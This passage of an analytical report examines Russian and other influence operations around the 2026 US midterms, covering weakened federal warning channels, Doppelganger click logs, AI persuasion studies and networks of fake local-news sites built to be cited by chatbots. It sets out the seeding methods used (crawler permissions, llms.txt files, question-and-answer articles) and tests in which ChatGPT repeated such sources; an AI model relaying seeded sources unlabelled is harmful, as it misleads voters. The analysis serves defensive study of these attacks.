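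- **August 2025:** Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she would wind down most of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on the subject.

The earlier system could act within a day. In October 2024 a faked video appeared to show someone destroying ballots for Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The next day the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said publicly that Russian operators had made it. Researchers attributed the video to Storm-1516. An AI developer could not have identified the source unless its own model had made the video, and a platform would not have had the intelligence to do so.

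The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* notes that Obama, Trump in his first term and Biden all added to these protections, but the second Trump administration has rolled many of them back. Two days before the 2026 midterms, Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quoted a CNN report that the channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016. Intelligence agencies were still following Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts, but cuts had made it harder to pass on what they learned. DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) includes similar accounts of weaker cooperation with the states and industry.

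Some information sharing remained. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, said in October that their access to information had improved under the new intelligence chief, Jay Clayton (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*). Their remarks are more persuasive because they come from the president's opponents, but briefings for members of Congress do not reach county election offices.

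As far as is publicly known, no federal replacement for the old channels was in place for the midterms, and states made their own arrangements. *States are building their own election defense networks as federal support evaporates* (Johnson, 2026) describes officials who feared criminal investigation if they ignored federal directives they did not trust. Such officials may be slow to share suspicious domains with the federal government through any channel. Company threat reports and independent monitors now supply more of what the public knows, although *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) calls their information only a "glimpse".

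### What Europe does instead

European governments have kept their units and added sanctions. Viginum still publishes technical reports that name domains and companies. In December 2024 the EU sanctioned two more people connected with Doppelganger, including an official in Russia's Presidential Administration, and a year later it sanctioned CopyCop's John Mark Dougan. The sanctions are unlikely to stop Dougan from publishing in Moscow, but they could make it riskier for a Western hosting company to keep him as a customer.

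The EU's Digital Services Act also makes some sharing compulsory. The largest platforms must keep a public archive of advertisements and give qualified researchers access to public data. Researchers had used this kind of archive to trace Doppelganger's Facebook advertisements. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to meet the archive and data-access requirements. None of the violations concerned what X allowed its users to post, although JD Vance, the US vice-president, had described the expected fine as a punishment for refusing to censor.

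### The free-speech objections

Critics in the United States argue that an agency with power over a company can't simply share information with it, because the company will treat a suggestion as an order. Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued the Biden administration on these grounds. Elvis Chan, an FBI agent, testified in the case that platforms took down about half of the election posts the bureau flagged. Critics took this as proof that the bureau influenced what Americans could read. The government's defenders replied that the platforms were evidently free to refuse, since they left the other half up.

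The Supreme Court dismissed *Murthy v. Missouri* in June 2024 by six votes to three. It held that the plaintiffs had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own rules, caused the removal of their posts. It did not decide when persuasion becomes coercion, so both sides still cite the case.

The objection is strongest where officials dealt with Americans' posts. During the 2020 election CISA forwarded complaints from state officials to the platforms, including some about ordinary voters who had got something wrong. Warnings about foreign operations can also lead companies to suppress true stories. In October 2020, after months of FBI warnings about hacked material, Twitter blocked a New York Post article based on files from Hunter Biden's laptop. The laptop was real, and Twitter reversed its decision within two days.

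Cloned news sites raise fewer of these problems, because whether the Washington Post owns washingtonpost[.]pm is a factual question that the newspaper can easily answer. Invented outlets are harder to judge. Most of what 50 States of Lie published, for example, was opinion that an American could lawfully hold. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda to them. Americans therefore have some right to read such material, even if its foreign authors have no right to publish it in the US.

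Prosecutors avoided this question in 2024 by relying on payments and trademarks instead of the articles' content. A judge also reviewed the evidence first, which doesn't happen when an official emails a platform. A critic could still object that the government closed a publication without giving its owner a hearing first or having to prove any of its stories false.

Sharing between companies raises a separate concern, since the First Amendment restrains only the government. If one company wrongly lists a user as part of an operation and others copy the list, an innocent person could lose several accounts at once and not know whom to ask for a correction. Companies can reduce this risk by checking tips against their own records before banning anyone. OpenAI seems to have done this with Storm-2035 and No Bell.

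Bondi said she closed the FBI's task force partly to end the risk of "further weaponization", and Gabbard made a similar argument about the intelligence centre. A narrower remedy was available, such as forbidding officials to ask for the removal of posts. The closures also weakened work to which the objection hardly applies. For example, three agencies did not need to ask anyone to take down the Bucks County video when they announced that Russians had faked it.

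## How many people do the fakes reach, and do chatbots repeat them?

Doppelganger's links drew about 3,300 clicks a day over the eight months for which logs survive. Storm-1516's fakes reportedly get tens of millions of views, though a view on X takes much less attention than a click. Nobody has measured how many people either operation persuaded. Chatbots can also lead readers to such sites. In two American tests in autumn 2026, they cited sites posing as local news in about half their answers.

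### Pages, readers and changed minds

Most figures about fake news sites, such as NewsGuard's 906 fakes, count pages. Researchers need server logs or a platform's view counts to learn how many people saw those pages. To learn how many changed their minds, they have to compare people who saw the material with similar people who didn't, which is difficult outside a survey.

### Doppelganger's click logs

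The best readership data come from Keitaro records that BayLfV, Bavaria's domestic intelligence office, obtained in July 2024. The records covered two servers, one handling links on X and the other links on Facebook. BayLfV's *Doppelgänger* reports 828,842 clicks over 250 days from 1 November 2023. Keitaro had automatically deleted older records. Most of the visitors were in Germany, France, the United States and Ukraine.

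The office also wrote that the operation had reached more than three quarters of a million users, but it had counted clicks, and one person can click several times. The operators usually opened each link themselves before releasing it, so the first visit recorded for an article often came from a Russian internet address. The software also classified visitors as people or automated programs, but the published total does not separate the two.

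Other gaps make the total too low. BayLfV stressed that the operation also ran on other servers, and the logs leave out the probably much larger group of people who read a headline under an advertisement and scrolled on. The European research group AI Forensics estimated in *No Embargo in Sight* (2024) that a pro-Russian network's Facebook advertisements reached 38 million accounts in France and Germany between August 2023 and March 2024. That figure probably counts many accounts more than once, because it adds up the reach of separate advertisements. Even so, the difference between 38 million and 828,842 suggests that most people who saw the advertisements never opened an article.

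Many of the clicks led to pages other than cloned news sites. The operators also sent readers to outlets they had invented and to genuine articles that suited them, including a press release from Germany's federal statistics office and stories in Focus and the Berliner Zeitung. BayLfV lists 19 of the most used clone addresses and how often each appeared in the operators' campaigns. Der Spiegel's clone at spiegel[.]ltd appeared 317 times and washingtonpost[.]pm, the site of the House of Cards article, 99 times. Together the 19 addresses account for 2,595 of the 7,983 campaigns, or about a third. If every campaign drew the same number of clicks, these clones received some 270,000 visits in eight months. The real share could be higher or lower. For example, a convincing copy of Der Spiegel may have attracted more clicks than an article on an unknown site.

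Readers also lost interest quickly, within 24 hours for even the most clicked articles, so the operators had to keep producing new ones. The short version of BayLfV's *Doppelgänger* reports a peak of almost 160,000 clicks in January 2024. After that, traffic from Facebook collapsed, while traffic from X fell in February and then levelled off. The operators still made 337 new campaigns in the last week of May, their busiest week, even though they had fewer readers by then.

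### The operators' claims and Thomas Rid's argument

The Social Design Agency gave its client much larger numbers. According to leaked files that European newsrooms reported on in September 2024, the agency credited its bots with 33.9 million comments in the first four months of that year. That would be about 280,000 a day, while its plan for France and Germany had called for 1,000 a day in each country. Clicks peaked at almost 160,000 a month, so the two servers can't have recorded more than about 640,000 over the same four months, which means the agency claimed at least 50 comments for every click. Many comments contained no link, so the logs don't disprove the claim, but the number of comments doesn't show how many people read them.

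Thomas Rid, who studies the history of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, explained such figures in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself*, a September 2024 essay in Foreign Affairs. A state-funded contractor has to show results, but neither it nor its client can easily check whether a German voter changed their mind, so the agency reported what it could count. Rid concluded that the campaign's biggest boost came from alarmed Western coverage, which the agency also passed off as proof of success.

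Rid's argument is a good reason to distrust the agency's figures, and the click logs support it. But the campaign may still have had some effect, since a contractor can exaggerate a small effect as easily as invent one. The Kremlin may also have wanted something other than persuasion, such as a steady supply of material for its own media. Rid's argument applies less well to Storm-1516, because outsiders can see its view counts on X without relying on a contractor's report.

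If journalists and researchers say nothing, readers may believe the fakes, but describing a failing operation as dangerous helps its managers keep their budget. Publishing an operation's reach figures when exposing it, as BayLfV did, reduces the second harm.

### Storm-1516 and the meaning of a view

Storm-1516 makes fewer but more elaborate fakes than Matryoshka and spreads them through networks of X accounts, where they often reach tens of millions of views, according to Novaknown. A single Matryoshka clip can also draw millions of views, as the fake edition of *Europe Today* about Zelensky's parents did in July 2026.

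The format is one reason for the difference from Doppelganger. Doppelganger's readers had to click a link from an unfamiliar account and wait for several redirects before they saw the story. A faked clip plays in the feed, so there are no clicks or redirects at which viewers might give up.

Views on X still aren't comparable to the clicks that BayLfV counted. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, whether or not they read it, and counts the same person again if the post reappears. The operators' own accounts can add views, and so can people who share a fake to mock it. If a fake got 20 million views and one in a hundred came from a different person who watched and took in the story, it would have reached 200,000 people, about a quarter of the clicks BayLfV counted in eight months. If the share were one in a thousand, it would have reached 20,000. Both shares are invented,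 because only X has the data to estimate the real one. On almost any plausible assumption, a successful Storm-1516 fake reaches more people than a typical Doppelganger article, but how many more is a guess.

### Six posts from one prompt

In the Fish Food case described earlier, six accounts posted texts from one prompt and drew from 57 to over 150,000 views. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to how many followers each account had.

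The figures mostly support this, though follower counts don't fully explain the difference in views. The account with the most views had about 725 times as many followers as the one with the fewest, but got over 2,600 times as many views. It got roughly one view for every four followers, while the smaller account got one for every 15. The larger account's followers may have been more active, other users may have shared its post, or its wording may have been better, since the posts in the batch were not identical.

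The comparison also can't show whether AI text does better or worse than human text, because AI wrote all of the posts. Testing this would require randomly assigning human-written and AI-written posts to similar accounts and counting the views. OpenAI took the follower counts on 26 January 2026, so the accounts may have had more or fewer followers when they posted. Even the post with 150,000 views may not have convinced anyone.

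AI helped in this case by making the text easy to produce. A single prompt, probably written in Russian, produced a whole batch of English comments. But the audience came from accounts that somebody had spent years building or had bought. The Rybar network behind the operation has about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Russian-language Telegram channel.

### Does AI-written propaganda persuade people?

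Surveys can measure how persuasive propaganda is, but they don't reproduce the way people come across it. The best-known early experiment is *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, which Josh Goldstein and colleagues published in 2024. They took six articles from covert Russian and Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write articles arguing the same points. They asked roughly 8,200 Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim. Of those who had read no article, 24.4 percent agreed, compared with 47.4 percent of those who had read the original propaganda and 43.5 percent of those who had read GPT-3's version.

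GPT-3's articles therefore had about five sixths of the original articles' effect. When a person edited the prompt or picked the better outputs, the AI articles were as persuasive as the originals. The study of DCWeekly described earlier likewise found that a real operation's articles stayed about as persuasive after the site switched to AI.

Later models write much better than GPT-3, but that may not make their short articles much more persuasive. A 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested political messages from 24 language models on about 26,000 Americans. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Once a model could write a coherent message that kept to the subject, further size added little. A small self-hosted model may therefore be good enough for an operation like CopyCop.

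*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025 by Hackenburg and another group of colleagues, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51 percent, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later. The operations in the threat reports mostly published articles and comments, so they weren't using AI in its most persuasive form. An operation that used chatbots to hold long private conversations with voters would be more concerning.

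The Goldstein figures allow a rough estimate of how many people Doppelganger could have persuaded. Suppose that each of the 828,842 clicks came from a different person who read a fake article to the end, and that the articles raised agreement by 19 to 23 percentage points, as in the experiment. Then between 160,000 and 190,000 people in several countries would have come to agree with one more claim, at least for a few minutes. These assumptions all push the estimate up, but the logs push it down by leaving out some servers and everyone who saw only the advertisements.

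Field evidence suggests a smaller effect. A 2023 study by Gregory Eady and colleagues of Russian accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US election combined repeated surveys of about 1,500 Americans with records of what had appeared in their feeds. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposures, and those who saw the most were mainly strong Republicans. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. A study of this size could miss a small effect, and it covers posts by trolls, not copied newspapers. But any operation has less chance to change minds if its stories mainly reach people who already agree with them.

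### How much does a Breakout Scale grade prove?

OpenAI usually reports an operation's reach as a grade on the Breakout Scale, which tracks where a story spread, not how many people saw it. An operation with a smaller audience can therefore get a higher grade. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI gave No Bell a low Category 4 for its articles on African news sites, though its largest Facebook page had some 3,000 followers. Fish Food probably had a larger audience, since many of the accounts that posted its material had tens of thousands of followers, but OpenAI put it at the top of Category 3.

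A grade also depends on when the developer stops the operation. The grade can rise as the operation's stories spread but can't fall, since a newspaper can't undo having repeated a story. If the operation had continued, its final grade would therefore have been at least as high as its grade on the day of the ban. Suppose a developer bans two operations in their third week. A popular politician would have repeated one operation's story a month later, while the other operation would never have found a reader. Both get Category 1, and the developer can present both as evidence that it acted early, although acting early made no difference in the second case.

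Publishing the date of an operation's first known post next to the date of the ban would help separate these cases. An operation still in Category 1 after a year is almost certainly weak, but one that reaches Category 1 in two weeks could be either.

The developers also grade their own cases. OpenAI has some reason to prefer both low grades, which suggest that its models do little harm, and high ones, which make its investigators' work look important. Its published correction of the Stop News grade counts in its favour. But the October 2026 Category 5 grade for Dark Clark rests partly on the operators' own reports, the sort of source that Rid warns about.

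The scale dates from 2020, before chatbots answered questions about the news, and none of its steps clearly fits a fake site that a chatbot cites. Such a site can have no community on social media and no press coverage, and still reach people through the chatbot's answers without their ever hearing its name.

### Sites built for chatbots

A chatbot with a search tool looks up web pages, reads them and writes an answer, usually with links to the pages it used. A reader may take the answer as the chatbot's own conclusion and never open the links.

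Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, tested this for the American broadcaster NPR shortly before the midterm elections by asking ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, with the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon describes itself as reporting on Kalamazoo and south-west Michigan, but it had published only 16 stories, all about McCann.

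The Beacon is an invented outlet, one of ten such sites that each promote a single Democrat in a close House race. The digital security firm VisionHeight had identified them as part of a group of 37. Nobody has found out who runs the sites. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee denied involvement, and JoAnna Mendoza, one of the candidates, told Huo that she didn't know who was behind them. Nothing links them to a foreign government, but they show how easily an unknown site can get into a chatbot's answers, and CopyCop could use the same methods.

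The operators had designed the sites for machines as much as for people. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes how they did it:

- The sites explicitly gave permission to a long list of AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies.
- Many articles took the form of questions and answers, close to what a voter might type.
- Every site had a file called llms.txt that listed its articles in plain text for language models. Most websites have no such file.
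- The source code labelled the pages as news articles.

Someone set up all 37 sites on 15 September 2026 and registered all but one within eight minutes. In its main test five weeks later, on 22 and 23 October, NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google search. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, 17 of which cited a site posing as a local news outlet. Gemini never cited it, though it declined to answer seven questions. The sites didn't appear on Google's first page of results or in its AI summaries.

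NPR asked each question once, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. With only 37 questions, the 51 percent rate could easily have been 35 or 67 percent by chance. The questions also concerned the kinds of races that the network covered, so ChatGPT would cite the network much less often in answers about elections in general. But when NPR repeated one question five times after hearing from OpenAI, ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time, though it still ranked McCann's plan as the most detailed in only some of the answers.

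Google may have done well in NPR's comparison with ChatGPT partly because its staff had already dealt with some of the problem. In early October, VisionHeight found at least one of the sites on Google's first page of results, above Ballotpedia, a well-known reference site on American elections. Google told NPR that it had detected a policy violation and taken "swift action".

Chatbots also cite older networks of partisan sites. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports on a NewsGuard audit, published that September, of 168 answers from seven chatbots. In 81 answers (48.2 percent), the chatbot cited at least one partisan site made to look like local news, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard has a commercial interest here too, but this result depends less on its judgement than its ratings do, because anyone can check whether an answer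 names a site's backers.

### Do chatbots repeat Russian stories?

Tests of chatbots on Russian material have produced very different numbers, mostly because researchers asked different questions and defined failure differently. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the false story in about a third of 450 answers, and 56 answers linked directly to the network. NewsGuard wrote some prompts as a neutral user would and others as a propagandist would, so the one-third figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would see a false story.

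*Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (The Star, 2026) describes a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. In 35 percent of the answers on foreign policy, the chatbots cited state-controlled media such as RT or China's Global Times. This rate is high, but it includes accurate sourcing, such as citing RT for what the Kremlin announced, as well as citations that may pass on a lie, such as citing RT for what happened in a Ukrainian town.

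The most reassuring result is that chatbots failed less often than search engines in an August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story as true or didn't challenge a false premise in the question. A search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The chatbots' better score is more impressive because they faced a stricter standard. They had to get the answer right, while a search engine passed if one good link appeared among nine bad ones. But the chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as the search engines listed them, so they did better because of how they used their sources, not because they had better ones.

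These tests cover state media and known Russian stories, and none measures how often chatbots cite cloned news sites. Doppelganger hid its clones from search engines and showed visitors outside the target country a different page, so a chatbot's search tool would rarely have found one. Chatbots are more likely to repeat material from invented outlets such as CopyCop's, because their operators leave them open to everyone. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* argues that chatbots can't reliably tell a Reuters report from a content farm's rewrite or a Russian site that uses the same format, as CopyCop's rewritten news does.

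### Deliberate seeding or a lack of other sources?

Researchers disagree about why chatbots cite Russian sites. NewsGuard and others think operators publish huge numbers of articles so that language models will absorb them, a practice they call LLM grooming. The Pravda network fits this explanation because it publishes millions of articles a year on sites with few human visitors.

Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested whether chatbots repeat false claims in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). They put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent repeated a false claim, and 8 percent referred to the Pravda network, usually with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed. The references came up mainly on obscure subjects, so the researchers blamed data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable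 material.

The two studies' citation rates are closer than their conclusions suggest. NewsGuard's was 12 percent (56 of 450 answers), and the other study's was 8 percent. They differ much more in how often the chatbots repeated the claims, probably largely because NewsGuard's prompts were tougher. The chatbots also changed between the two tests.

NPR's Michigan results suggest that both explanations can be right. Somebody clearly built the 37 sites to attract chatbots, which is seeding, but it worked best where little else existed. When NPR asked about five Michigan city council candidates covered by one of the sites, the Wolverine State Report, ChatGPT cited that site every time. Few newspapers write about city council candidates, so 16 articles or fewer can make a new site the best match for a question. An operation that wants to mislead people about Zelensky has to compete with thousands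 of reports from real newsrooms, so it would do better to invent a story so specific that nobody else has covered it. Storm-1516's fakes, such as the false story about the purchase of Highgrove House, fit this description, at least until fact-checkers respond.

If operators succeed by publishing in bulk, developers should remove the sites from training data and search results. If they succeed because of data voids, another site can fill the gap when one is removed, so it is better for a chatbot to tell users when it has found only one source.

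### How developers filter sources

When NPR asked Google and OpenAI about the Michigan sites, Google said that its AI features rely on its search ranking, which is designed to block spam and abuse. OpenAI's spokesman said that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can "make their own judgements", and that the company acts to improve the chatbot's responses when someone reports a problem. Bot Mutiny notes that it is unclear what OpenAI changed after NPR reported the sites, and ChatGPT continued to cite the Beacon.

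OpenAI's reply has some merit, because a chatbot that cited only large newspapers would leave out honest small ones. But people can't judge a source without knowing what kind of source it is, and ChatGPT's answer gave Michigan voters no indication that the Beacon wrote only about McCann.

A ban on an operator's ChatGPT account doesn't solve this problem, because ChatGPT's search tool can still find articles that the operator produces some other way. The search tool could block known domains, but the list would go out of date as quickly as a list of Doppelganger's redirects. A filter could instead look for the traits that exposed the 37 sites, such as their age, shared registration time and single subject. It would wrongly reject some new local papers, and a patient operator could get around the age check by registering sites a year early.

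A chatbot that declines to answer, as Gemini did seven times, avoids the bad source but gives the voter no information. Labeling the source has a smaller downside. In May 2026 NewsGuard announced that its reliability ratings now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses, according to Novaknown. A rating can only help with sites that somebody has already assessed, and the Kalamazoo Beacon was five weeks old when ChatGPT recommended its candidate.
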